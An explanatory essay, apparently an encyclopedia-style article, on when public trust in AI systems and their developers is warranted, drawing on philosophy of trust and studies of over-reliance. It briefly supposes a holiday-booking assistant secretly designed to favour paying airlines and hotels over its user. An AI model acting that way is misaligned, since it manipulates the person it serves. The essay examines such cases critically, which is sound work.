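# When Public Trust in AI Systems Is Warranted

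## What trust is and how it differs from reliance

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a society's trust in AI systems and the companies that make them. Most members of the public cannot inspect these systems, and many did not choose to be affected by them. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) point out that people who trust a capable system too little miss its benefits, while people who trust it too much may rely on it when doing so is unsafe, hand over private information or fall for manipulation. Most of the terms for distinguishing these cases come from work on trust between people. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier complained of "a strange silence on the topic" in moral philosophy, and much of the later philosophical work starts from her paper.

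A woman goes to hospital with a persistent cough. A technician scans her chest, an AI model finds nothing suspicious in the images, and a radiologist with forty more scans to read that afternoon signs the report. She goes home. If someone asked her whether she trusts AI, she might well say no, or that she had never thought about it. Yet she now depends heavily on the model to detect a tumour if there is one. She also depends to some extent on the radiologist, who should look at the images and not only at the model's result, on the hospital, which should have tested the product on patients like her before buying it, and on the company that makes it, which should have been honest about the product's errors.

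### The parties and the task

Trust of this kind involves someone who trusts, someone who is trusted, and something the trust covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a survey by Carolyn McLeod, quotes a common formula from the political theorist Russell Hardin, "A trusts B to do X". Baier prefers "A trusts B with valued thing C", as when someone leaves a possession in another person's care. Her version makes clear that the trusted party has some discretion over the thing, within limits. She imagines a babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better. The babysitter means well but acts in an untrustworthy way, because he takes charge of more than the parents handed over. A hospital that read the woman's scan perfectly but then sold the images to train another company's product would also be exceeding what it was entrusted with, even if the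 product did good.

The contract between a person and a party they trust is whatever the person trusts the party to deliver, whether the party promised it or only implied it. It need not be a legal contract. Specifying the contract helps avoid blanket statements about trust. In *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (2017), Tallant observes that someone may think a colleague thoroughly trustworthy and still not trust him to fetch her children from school, if she knows him only from work. Some trust has no such specific content. Tallant also notes that a baby trusts its parents without trusting them to do anything in particular. Part of what people mean when they say that they trust or don't trust "AI" may be just as indefinite.

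Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is the property that makes it appropriate to trust someone or something. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, stress that a system can easily deserve trust that people withhold, or receive trust that it does not deserve. They separate both trust and trustworthiness from trusting behaviour, such as lying down in the scanner, which is poor evidence of the attitude. Cogley illustrates this in *Trust and the Trickster Problem* with a wife whose husband has been unfaithful. She may decide not to check up on him when he travels, because checking would wear her out and upset the children. She is taking a gamble, and Cogley says that she entrusts the marriage to him but does not trust him. A patient whose hospital offers only one way of reading scans may likewise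 entrust her scan to it without trusting it.

Trusting someone also means accepting that they could harm you. Baier first defines trust as accepting that someone could bear you ill will, or lack good will toward you, without expecting that they do. A person who trusts others gives them an opportunity to harm her and is confident that they will not take it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, past some threshold, the more a person monitors and constrains others, the less she trusts them. If the woman paid a second radiologist to read every image independently, she would be less exposed to the model's mistakes and would trust it less, even though the model would work as well as before.

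A patient can trust without knowing that she is vulnerable. Baier writes that people notice trust as they notice air, "only when it becomes scarce or polluted". But Baier also suggests that proper trust should survive both parties becoming aware of it. A patient who learns only afterwards that a model read her scan will find out whether her trust survives.

### Betrayal and disappointment

Most philosophers treat trust as reliance with something added. Relying on a thing or a person means acting on a prediction of how it will behave, without assuming anything about its motives or commitments. People rely on shelves to hold books and on buses to turn up.

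Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by asking what reaction would fit if things went wrong. Trust leaves a person open to betrayal, which mere reliance does not. For example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because they were counting on his habits and not on any good will towards them.

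Trust and reliance often occur together, and reliance can continue after trust ends. Baier describes a shop where someone has poisoned the food, but customers with nowhere else to go keep buying. They rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, and they may also still trust him to want his customers unharmed.

Suppose now that the woman did have a tumour and the model missed it. In one version the tumour was faint, and the model misses a certain share of such tumours, a share that the company had published and the hospital had weighed. She has suffered a terrible loss, but it is hard to say that anyone betrayed her. In another version the company knew that its model did badly on images from that make of scanner and kept quiet to save the sale. The tumour and the miss are the same, and "betrayal" is now exactly the right word.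 She had been trusting the company to be honest, whether or not she had ever put it to herself that way. (Philosophers dispute whether a model could itself betray anyone.)

Feeling betrayed does not prove that a person trusted someone, since people can feel betrayed by an honest accident. Cogley therefore refines Baier's test by asking whether the person would *reasonably* feel betrayed. Even so, parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting him to abuse the favour, in the hope that he will become more responsible. If he does abuse it, disappointment seems a more fitting reaction than betrayal, though most people would say that the parents had trusted him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets such "therapeutic" trust aside as unusual. That seems fair, but it means that Baier's test offers a good sign of trust and not quite a definition.

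### Confidence

The woman has probably never heard of the people who built the model, so she has no view of them. She may loosely believe that hospitals cannot buy just any product, that doctors need licences, and that somebody would get into trouble if things went badly wrong. Manzini and colleagues call this confidence, or "assured reliance". It rests on outside norms and mechanisms, such as professional rules, certification and law, and requires no opinion of anyone's character. They report an argument that people who cannot judge the motives of those they deal with should ask for assurances and guarantees instead of trusting them, particularly when the other side may have competing interests.

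Seligman (2001), in *Trust and the Changing Terms of Social Solidarity*, distinguishes trust from reliance more sharply. In his view, someone who says she trusts her doctor is not quite correct, because she has confidence in the doctor's abilities and in the system that awarded the doctor's degree. He makes the same objection to Baier, who had written that she trusts her plumber, because the plumber knows she can refuse to pay him, warn the neighbours and complain to the Better Business Bureau. Seligman would call it trust if she rushed out and left her baby with him.

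This account is a little too simple for the hospital case, because sanctions give confidence only where somebody can detect the failure. Baier will soon know if the pipe leaks, but the woman may not learn for two years that the model missed something. Even then, she may never learn whether the miss was bad luck or the result of something the company hid. The rules also need people to enforce them, and she has to either trust those people to be diligent or rely on further rules to make them so. Confidence probably changes whom people have to trust more often than it removes the need for trust.

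The sociologist Niklas Luhmann's *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000) also distinguishes confidence from trust, but by whether a person sees herself as having a choice. Someone who leaves the house every morning without a weapon, never considering the alternative, is confident. Someone who hires a babysitter, knowing that it could turn out badly, trusts, and will regret her own decision if it does. Seeing a doctor can involve either. By this standard, the hospital could turn the woman's confidence into trust without changing any rule or guarantee, by telling her that she may ask for a reading without AI. Manzini and colleagues use the earlier contrast when they write about AI, and it is more useful for asking what laws and audits do. Luhmann's distinction still matters for public trust because many people affected by AI were never offered a choice.

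### What trust adds to reliance

Philosophers agree much less about what trust adds to reliance. For Baier, it is good will. Karen Jones refined this view in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996), which Cogley quotes. For Jones, trusting someone means being optimistic that her good will and competence will extend to our dealings with her, and expecting that knowing we are counting on her will move her, "directly and favorably", to do what we are counting on her to do. Jones includes competence because "the incompetent deserve our trust almost as little as the malicious".

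Cogley objects that a trickster can rely on someone's good will without trusting them. Bernie Madoff, the investment fraudster, could tell a victim that he was counting on her money to close a deal, and could believe, correctly, that this would move her to help. He would be relying on her good will and competence, but if she turned him down he would have no grounds to feel betrayed. Cogley therefore adds that the person who trusts must believe she is *entitled* to the other's good will. But trust may not require a belief in good will at all, since people seem to trust strangers without supposing that the strangers feel much towards them. Jones herself later gave up the view because she thought that good will leaves out too many cases if defined narrowly, and means only that the person has some positive motive if defined broadly. The view is even harder to apply to companies, since it is not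 obvious what good will towards one patient would be in a firm that employs thousands.

In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), Hardin explains trust by self-interest. He argues that one person trusts another when she thinks it is in the other's interest to take her interests seriously. In a passage reproduced by the archives project InterPARES Trust, he writes that "you value the continuation of our relationship", and so you treat my interests as part of your own. Hardin calls this encapsulated interest. The account suits commerce well because a company that wants its customers back next year has a reason to treat them decently.

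McLeod's counterexample is an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants them around to daydream about. He reliably serves most of their interests but ignores one that they don't know he is slighting, and he hardly seems trustworthy. The example also applies to companies, because a company's interest in keeping its customers protects them only in matters they can see, and in the case of the woman with the cough, the customer is the hospital.

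Katherine Hawley's account of trust does not appeal to motives. In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), quoted in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, she says that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. The commitment may be explicit or implicit, may come with a job, and may be unwelcome. It need not be a commitment to the person who trusts. Hawley imagines a parent who drinks several glasses of wine at home because a friend has promised to give the parent's daughter a lift back from a party. The parent trusts the friend to keep a promise made to the daughter. This is close to the woman's position, since any promise the company made was to the hospital.

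Hawley's account has counterexamples too. Andrew Kirton describes an enlisted sailor, struggling in the water after his ship sank, who trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. When the rescuers did their duty, he felt betrayed. Hawley also came to doubt whether trust in groups can be distinguished from reliance on them, which makes any claim about trust in a company less certain. Her account is still the easiest of these to apply to companies, because an outsider can often find out what a company committed itself to and whether it did it, but can rarely find out what it wanted. This practical advantage does not show that she is right about trust between friends.

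Hawley's account also explains distrust, which is more than the absence of trust. Jones calls trust and distrust "contraries but not contradictories" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*), meaning that it is possible to neither trust nor distrust someone. Hawley gives the example of two armed strangers who meet in a Wild West desert where everyone knows that anything goes. Each may try to predict whether the other will shoot, but neither trust nor distrust is appropriate, because neither stranger has made a commitment not to shoot.

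Hawley holds that to distrust someone is to believe that she has a commitment and yet not rely on her to meet it. Tallant replies that this definition is too broad. A shopper may be sure that an online retailer will deliver by Christmas, as it has promised, and still buy from the local shop to support it. She does not rely on the retailer, but she does not distrust it either. Tallant therefore adds that a person who distrusts someone must decline to rely on them because she doubts that they will meet the commitment.

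With that amendment, a patient who has never heard of the company behind the model neither trusts nor distrusts the company. The same is true of a patient who declines the AI reading because she would rather talk to a radiologist. She starts to distrust the company when she thinks it owes her hospital honest error rates and doubts that the hospital will get them, even if she suspects only carelessness and not malice. If few people in a poll say they trust AI companies, that alone doesn't show that the rest distrust them.

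### Developers and their documents

If trust in a company depends largely on its commitments, it helps to know where the company writes them down. A developer is the organisation that trains an AI model and decides on its release; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. A hospital's scan reader may come from a smaller firm that built it on a developer's model, in which case the woman's contract involves more companies than she would guess.

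The large developers publish several kinds of document about their models. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangers to test for, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and what to do if it finds them, such as delaying a release. A system card comes out with a particular model and reports the developer's tests, their results and the model's known weaknesses. A model specification sets out how a model should behave and why, including when it should refuse a request and whose instructions it should put first. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution.

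A developer's stated values are the principles, policies and promises it publishes about itself or its models. Safety frameworks, system cards and model specifications involve different kinds of trust. Someone who trusts a developer because of its safety framework is trusting it to keep a promise about its future conduct. Someone who goes by a system card is trusting the developer to have told the truth about tests that few outsiders can repeat. A model specification describes how the developer wants the model to behave, but the model may not behave that way.

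Whether the woman was right to trust anybody is a separate question. The answer depends roughly on whether the other party deserves her trust and whether she trusts them for that reason. If her trust rests partly on a developer's principles, it also matters whether the developer has to act on those principles even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, or whether a product that works is enough. Developers sometimes act against what they have published, and models sometimes act against their specifications, so there is also the question of how these departures affect the trust people had placed in either.

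## What makes trust warranted

A doctor may trust a model that reads scans very well for a poor reason, such as its elegant interface. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) calls such trust unwarranted, even if the model never fails the doctor.

Their definitions cover one person, one AI model and one contract. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model to keep the contract if she perceives the model as trustworthy and accepts vulnerability to what it does. If she perceives no risk, she does not trust it, however often she uses it. Her trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, meaning that someone could, at least in theory, change her trust by changing the model's ability to keep the contract. Otherwise her trust is unwarranted. Distrust is warranted if the model's inability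 to keep the contract causes it.

Whether trust is warranted depends largely on the contract, meaning what the model is trusted to do. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly only half the time, no better than chance. Such a model could still be useful if it were right about nearly every image from one make of scanner and wrong about nearly every image from another. A radiologist who knew this could trust it with images from the first make, and could do well with the second by believing the opposite of its answer.

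### Changing the model and watching the trust

The causal definition suggests a test in which researchers measure how much people trust a model, change the model's real ability, and measure trust again. A larger change in trust means that more of the original trust was warranted.

Suppose the radiologists at a hospital rate their trust in a model at 8 out of 10 while it finds 90% of tumours. Researchers then secretly swap in a version that finds 60%, leaving the screens unchanged and using old scans so that no patient is at risk. After a month of comparing the model's answers with biopsy results, the radiologists rate their trust at 4. Much of their original trust was warranted because it depended on the model's ability. At another hospital, the same swap moves the rating from 8 to 7.8, so nearly all the trust there must have rested on something else.

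Jones, Wong and colleagues ran something close to this test with psychology undergraduates in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In one experiment, the model argued for the right answer in all of the first four discussions with some participants, and for a wrong answer in all four with others. In the fifth discussion, it always argued for a wrong answer to a question that the participant had answered correctly and confidently.

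Participants who learned the correct answer after every discussion gave in to the adviser 67% of the time if it had been right before and 21% of the time if it had been wrong. Participants who never learned the correct answers gave in 38% of the time to the adviser with the good record and 48% of the time to the one with the bad record, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, which ended on a question the participant felt unsure about, the rates were 90% and 89%.

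These figures measure whether people followed advice, which they can do without trusting it. In the earlier experiment, participants rated the good adviser as wrong less often than the bad one, yet followed both equally. Still, the contrast is large. With the same adviser and similar students, reliance tracked the adviser's accuracy only where people could find out how accurate it had been. Whether trust is warranted therefore depends partly on a person's surroundings. The woman with the cough may wait two years for feedback, and members of the public who never see the evidence must depend on somebody who does.

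The participants behind the 67% figure had good reason to listen to the adviser, which had been right four times out of four, but its advice led most of them to abandon a correct answer. A good record supports trust only while whatever produced it stays the same, and developers update their models often.

### Evidence from inside and outside the model

Jacovi and colleagues describe two routes by which a model's trustworthiness can produce trust. The first, intrinsic trust, comes from understanding how the model actually reaches its decisions and finding that the process matches one's own idea of good reasoning. They compare this to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies. The patient need not follow the studies, as long as she knows they are respectable and support the doctor's claims. But a patient with no idea of what good reasoning about a scan looks like cannot gain intrinsic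 trust in a model that reads scans, however simple and open the model is.

People can also easily mistake a persuasive explanation for evidence of how a model reached its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with AI answers, half of which were correct. Participants who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the correct ones. The rate was 76% for those who also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, and 75% for those who read an explanation written afterwards in the answer's favour. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct.

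Their figures are somewhat more favorable to the traces than that. They imply that people accepted a little over half of the wrong answers whether or not they saw a trace, and about 58% when they saw a one-sided explanation. When participants read arguments both for and against the answer, they accepted about 47% of the wrong ones. With only 25 people in each group, differences of a few points prove little, though the two-sided explanations look promising. A more basic problem is that a trace may not record how the model reached its answer. If it doesn't, it cannot support intrinsic trust, even when it helps people guess which answers are right.

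Extrinsic trust comes from how the model behaves, as when a patient trusts a doctor for her long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence can be an expert's opinion, the model's performance in actual use, or its results on a test set, a collection of cases with known answers. Jacovi and colleagues observe that extrinsic trust is essentially trust in the evaluation, so the evaluation must be trustworthy too. The test cases need correct labels and must resemble the cases the model will handle, and conditions must not have changed much since the test. The score must also measure what the contract promises. For example, researchers have several formal measures of fairness, and no system can satisfy all of them, so a certificate that a model "passed a fairness test" does not show which measure it satisfied.

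Most people have access only to extrinsic evidence. This is not a serious disadvantage if the evaluation is good, since few patients could check a surgeon's reasoning either.

### Being right and having good reason

Manzini and colleagues distinguish trust that is justified because the trusted party is trustworthy from trust that is justified because the available evidence supports thinking so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first kind "well-grounded", keeps "justified" for trust that is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and treats both as kinds of warrant. Manzini and colleagues hold that trustworthiness is what ultimately matters, but most of their discussion concerns evidence because that is all people have to go on. They require only that the evidence make trust reasonable, not compulsory, so a patient with good reason to trust a model makes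 no mistake if she asks for a radiologist anyway.

The causal condition is different again, and three cases pull it apart from the other two.

A doctor who trusts an excellent AI model because its interface looks expensive has well-grounded trust, but that trust is unwarranted by Jacovi and colleagues' definition. The doctor would trust the model just as much if the company shipped a faulty update behind the same interface. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Ghassemi and others in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. Polish is still weak evidence of quality because, as Jacovi and colleagues point out, polished interfaces and good models tend to go together, since a company with a large budget can afford both. Someone who knew nothing else about two products might reasonably lean towards the more polished one. But once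 companies notice that buyers respond to polish, those with poor models will buy it too, and polish will stop being evidence of quality.

In an experiment with 301 participants, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024). *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which reports the result, suggests that people take length and fluency as signs of expertise.

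Suppose a bad model passes an honest audit. The auditors are competent and report truthfully, but by bad luck their sample contains few of the tumours that the model misses. A patient who trusts the model because of the audit has good evidence and cannot fairly be blamed. But her trust is not well-grounded, and it is not warranted in the causal sense either, because the model has no trustworthiness to cause it. The experimental test could miss this. If the model had been much worse, it would have failed the audit and she would not have trusted it, so her trust does depend on the model's ability. The test can show that trust rises and falls with ability, but someone still has to check that the model is good enough.

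Distrust can go wrong in similar ways. If hospital staff stop using a good model because of a false rumour that it misses tumours in women, their distrust is unwarranted. Whether it is also unreasonable depends on where the rumour came from. An anonymous post online would hardly justify abandoning a useful tool, but a report from two radiologists at another hospital would be a good reason to pause and check. If the staff still refuse to use the model after it passes a careful test on women's scans, their distrust is no longer reasonable. And if the model turned out to have a different fault, they would have been right to avoid it, but only by luck.

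### Why more trust is not the goal

Jacovi and colleagues use "misuse" for trust that exceeds trustworthiness, and "disuse" for trust that falls short of it. The patient whose hospital relies on the bad model is exposed to misuse, while the patients whose hospital shelved the good one suffer from disuse, since some of their tumours may go unseen. Manzini and colleagues add that disuse may affect some groups more than others. Older people, and communities disadvantaged by earlier technologies, may be more inclined to distrust AI and so could miss out on good healthcare or education.

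When developers and governments try to raise trust in an AI system, they can cause its users to make more errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly on 80 scans and wrongly on 20. A radiologist follows it on 70 of the 80 and on 5 of the 20, and overrules it on the rest. She makes 15 errors, 10 by overruling a correct answer and 5 by following a wrong one. She then attends a course on the benefits of AI, starts following the model every time, and makes 20 errors. If the course were judged by a survey of her trust, it would still count as a success.

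Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, argue that making people more willing to rely on a system only reduces disuse. To avoid relying on wrong answers, people need to be able to recognise reasons not to rely on the system. They report that many researchers assume explaining an AI system's decisions will increase trust in it, but that experiments have given mixed results. One possible reason is that a good explanation can expose a fault. An explanation that makes people trust a faulty model less is working as it should. Other ways of preventing excessive trust include showing people a system's past performance, its known limits and examples of its failures.

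Peters and Visser think it may help to treat trust and distrust as two separate dimensions, so that a person can have a high degree of both. Contracts may explain much of this more simply. The radiologist with two makes of scanner trusts the model with one and distrusts it with the other, and both attitudes are warranted. Such distrust makes an imperfect model usable. Since a model that could keep every relevant contract may be too hard to build, Jacovi and colleagues think developers should want their users to have warranted distrust.

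*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) gives a harder example. A health insurer uses an AI system to estimate people's risk of future illness and raises their premiums based on the estimates. Independent agencies have certified the system. Paaßen and colleagues argue that a customer may still be justified in distrusting it, because the insurer profits if the system overestimates her risk, she cannot see how it works, and perhaps no machine should make such decisions.

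Their example shows that passing every item on a checklist does not settle whether someone should trust a system, but the reasons they give bear on trust in different ways. The insurer's incentive is evidence about its conduct, so it can justify distrust even if, as they allow, the insurer does not overcharge anyone. In that case, the distrust would be justified but unwarranted. The customer cannot see how the system works, so she has too little intrinsic evidence, though a good certificate might make up for that. A customer could also object to machines making the decision while believing that the insurer will keep every promise it has made. She would then be rejecting the arrangement more than distrusting the insurer, and no audit of the system's accuracy could answer her objection.

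### Principles and audits as evidence about a developer

Jacovi and colleagues do not apply their definition to developers, and say that whether trust in a developer is warranted is "ill-defined". The definition is harder to apply to people than to models. Someone may be able and willing to keep a promise but break it because she catches a cold, and it is then hard to say whether she was trustworthy.

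This difficulty seems to be about luck, and it need not rule out the idea. If a developer hired staff for the safety tests it had promised and meant to run them, but missed the deadline because of a flood, it was trustworthy but unlucky. The case does show that willingness has to count alongside ability. Trust in a developer is then warranted if the developer is able and willing to keep the contract, and if people trust it because of that or because of good evidence of it. Distrust is warranted if people distrust the developer because it is unable or unwilling to keep the contract.

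Manzini and colleagues similarly divide trust into trust in competence and trust in alignment with the user's values and interests. They imagine an AI assistant that books holidays. Its user thinks of it as a friend who knows her tastes, but its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access to her. If the assistant is very good at booking holidays, as it may be, she would be right to trust its competence, but she would still be wrong to trust that its developer is aligned with her interests.

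Users can see competence more easily than alignment, so for alignment they often have to rely on what a developer publishes. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to work out how much this published evidence should change anyone's mind. That depends on how much more often the evidence appears when a claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose a member of the public thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer will keep a stated contract, such as a promise to delay any model that fails a safety test. The developer then publishes a principle declaring its commitment to safety. Suppose also that 95% of developers that would keep the contract would publish such a principle, as would 90% of those that would not. Out of 200 developers, 100 of each kind, 95 keepers and 90 non-keepers would publish it. A developer that publishes the principle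 therefore has a 95 in 185 chance of being a keeper, so her estimate should rise from 50% to about 51%.

Suppose an audit of the developer's procedures is also available, and 95% of keepers would pass it but only 30% of non-keepers. If she starts again from 50%, a pass should raise her estimate to 76%. Out of 100 keepers and 100 non-keepers, 125 developers would pass, and 95 of them would be keepers.

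| What she learns | Keepers (of 100) | Non-keepers (of 100) | Chance that the developer is a keeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| It published the principle | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| It did not publish the principle | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| It passed the audit | 95 | 30 | 76% |
| It failed the audit | 5 | 70 | 7% |

Keepers are just as likely to publish the principle as to pass the audit. The audit is better evidence only because passing is harder for non-keepers than publishing. If they learned to pass it 90% of the time, perhaps by choosing their own auditors, it would be no better evidence than the principle. The table also shows that when nearly everyone publishes principles, publishing them is almost no evidence of being a keeper, but refusing to is stronger evidence of being a non-keeper.

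A developer that does not keep its principles may still have a reason to publish them. Manzini and colleagues note a complaint that companies immediately improve their reputations by signing up to commitments and face few concrete consequences for ignoring them. They recommend that developers publish guiding principles, but they treat such documentation as a signal of trustworthiness, not proof. Even a principle with almost no value as evidence can be useful if it is precise enough for someone to show that the developer broke it, because auditors then know what to test. For example, they can check whether a developer kept a promise to delay a model that fails a named test, but they cannot check a statement such as "We care deeply about safety."

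The result depends on the figures used. Someone who started at 20% would reach only 44% after the same audit. Real rates are difficult to estimate because a non-keeper can look just like a keeper until the promise becomes hard to keep. A broken promise is also evidence, and can change the estimate a great deal. Ferrario (2024) argues in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* that confidence in an AI system's trustworthiness is justified if it comes from a reliable process of assessment, roughly one that is usually right. By that standard, made-up pass rates could not justify 76% confidence in an actual developer. That would require knowing how well similar audits had identified keepers in the past.

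Whether 76% is high enough to warrant trust depends on what is at stake. That figure leaves almost a one in four chance that the developer will break its promise. Someone choosing a music recommendation app could happily accept those odds, but they would be a poor basis for letting a developer decide whether a dangerous model is safe to release.

### Provisional conditions

For both models and developers, then, trust appears to be warranted when it meets four conditions:

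1. There is a specified contract. The person, or someone acting for her, can say what the model or developer is supposed to do and in what circumstances.
2. The trusted party really is trustworthy. A model must be able to keep the contract, and a developer must be willing as well as able.
3. The evidence discriminates. Parties that will keep the contract must produce it considerably more often than parties that won't.
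4. The trust would change if the evidence did. A person who has read an excellent audit but would have trusted the developer whatever the audit had found does not meet this condition.

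## Whether AI systems themselves can be trusted

The definitions that Jacovi and colleagues proposed allow a person to trust a model, but many philosophers think that nobody can. Thomas Metzinger, who served on the expert group behind the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, called their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the usual reasoning behind such complaints:

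1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, has good will towards the person who trusts it, or respects moral obligations to her.
2. AI systems have no motives, good will or moral obligations.
3. Therefore, AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

If this is right, AI systems cannot be untrustworthy either. Asking whether a model is untrustworthy, in the way a swindler is, would be a category mistake. People could only rely on a model, as they rely on shelves.

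### Ryan's version

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) divides trust into confidence, competence, vulnerability, the possibility of betrayal and a view of the other party's motives. Ryan thinks AI can meet the first three conditions, since a patient can be confident in an AI that reads scans competently and suffer badly if it fails.

He denies that AI can betray anyone. In an example he takes from Tavani, a man is rushing his wife to hospital in a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. The man orders the robot to drive through a red light, and it refuses. He feels let down, but Tavani admits that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, because the robot's software left it no other option.

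Ryan considers three accounts of trust. Under the rational account, trusting someone just means predicting that he will do what is wanted, whatever his motive. Ryan's counterexample, taken from Nancy Potter, is a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour, so the rational account counts this as trust, but Ryan says they merely rely on him. The affective account requires good will, which a model doesn't have. The normative account requires someone who has an obligation to act in a certain way and can be blamed if he doesn't, and Ryan thinks blaming a model makes no sense. AI therefore fits only the rational account, which in his view describes reliance.

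Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy could help companies shift responsibility onto their products. He would therefore rather people spoke of "reliable AI" and kept "trustworthy" for the organisations behind it.

### Whether trust requires a motive

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023) quotes Blackburn's observation that people often trust others without knowing much about their psychology. This is true, but it weakens Ryan's argument less than it seems to. A patient who knows nothing about her surgeon's motives still assumes that he has some, and would probably be alarmed to learn that he didn't care whether she lived.

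Viehoff (2023) points out that the most prominent accounts of trust start from trust between people and follow an "agent-centered" model. A definition built on such cases will tend to exclude machines, which is some reason to doubt the premise but doesn't refute it. Hawley's account, which requires a commitment but no particular motive, shows that one can distinguish trust from reliance without requiring good will.

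It is harder to explain trust without either motives or commitments. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò suggest that a doctor trusts a medical AI system when she stops monitoring it. At first she checks its results and adjusts her opinion of it, and later she simply uses it. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, ask why reliance should involve monitoring at all. Most people rely on their shelves without monitoring them.

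Ryan's premise is too strong if it requires good will, but a weaker version seems right. When a person trusts someone in a way that leaves her open to betrayal, she thinks both that he will do what she trusts him to do and that he *ought* to. The argument then depends on whether there is anything a model ought to do.

### Obligations without a psychology

Simion and Kelp think AI systems can be trustworthy. They define trustworthiness as a strong disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and argue that objects acquire obligations from their functions. For example, a heart is supposed to pump blood, and it malfunctions if it beats too irregularly to do so, even though it has no desires.

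An artefact can have two sorts of function. Its design function is whatever its designer intended it to do. Its etiological function is the useful thing that earlier artefacts of its kind did and that helps explain why such artefacts still exist. Cutting is normally a knife's function in both senses. When the two functions conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological one.

Simion and Kelp describe a cancer detector whose design doesn't cover the simplest tumours. It works exactly as designed, so it meets all its design obligations. But cancer detectors exist partly because they find such tumours, so it breaches an etiological obligation and is less trustworthy than a detector that finds them. Simion and Kelp think this case also counts against applying Hawley's account to AI, because if a model's commitments came from its design, the bad detector would have kept them all.

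Trustworthiness, in their view, comes in degrees, and how much is enough, and for which tasks, depends on the context. This helps explain why checklists for trustworthy AI should vary. A system that scores loan applicants plausibly ought to be explainable, since people need to know why they were refused to improve their chances. A tumour detector may not need to be, because most patients would learn little from the explanation.

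The philosopher J. Adam Carter finds this persuasive for tumour detectors but doubts that it extends much further. A tumour detector's function is to represent something accurately, but many other systems have practical functions. AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system, exists to write programs that work, and YouTube's recommender exists to keep people watching, which sells advertisements. If practical functions create the relevant obligations, a recommender that kept everyone watching would be perfectly trustworthy, even if it promoted conspiracy videos, as YouTube's has. If only representational functions do, neither AlphaCode nor most other AI systems can be trustworthy. Carter concludes that the account may count too many systems as untrustworthy.

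Simion and Kelp could avoid this problem by saying that only functions that benefit the person who trusts the system count towards its trustworthiness. The tumour detector stays in use because it helps patients, whereas the recommender does so largely because it earns money for its owner. This change would separate AlphaCode from the recommender, but someone would have to examine the owner's interests before deciding whether a system was trustworthy.

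Another worry is that if having a function is enough to create an obligation, hearts and knives have obligations too. A sharp knife would then be trustworthy, yet a blunt one doesn't betray anyone. Simion and Kelp explain very well how a model can fail to do what it is supposed to do, but they have not shown that it owes anything to anyone, which is the part of trust that Ryan thought was missing.

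### A separate notion of trust for AI

Zanotti and colleagues instead ask what the idea of trustworthy AI is for. The European guidelines they examine list seven requirements, including privacy, fairness and human oversight, and accuracy falls under just one of them. They think people need the word "trustworthy" because accuracy in testing leaves out so much. For example, some systems for detecting skin cancer perform impressively overall but significantly worse on dark skin, and it may be impossible to reconstruct how such a system reached its diagnosis.

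One proposal is to distinguish two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI. Both involve reliability and an ethical element, and both give some assurance to a person who is vulnerable and unsure of the outcome. For people, the ethical element includes good will and moral obligation, while for AI it includes fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. Because trust in AI does not require motives on this view, a model's lack of them is no objection to trusting it.

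This could look like winning the argument by redefining the word. Zanotti and colleagues reply that the common core justifies using the word, and that they would not extend it to lifts and thermostats, which are less autonomous, less opaque and less often used to make such important decisions. They also accept that someone could treat "trustworthy AI" as a metaphor.

Some of their examples do not need a second notion of trust. If a hospital specifies that a detector must work on every skin tone, a detector that fails on dark skin is unreliable for that contract. Other requirements seem to belong to people, who decide, for example, how long a hospital stores a patient's scans. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026) object in *Beyond the algorithm* that accountability, privacy and data governance are presumably the work of humans, not algorithms.

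### Reliability first

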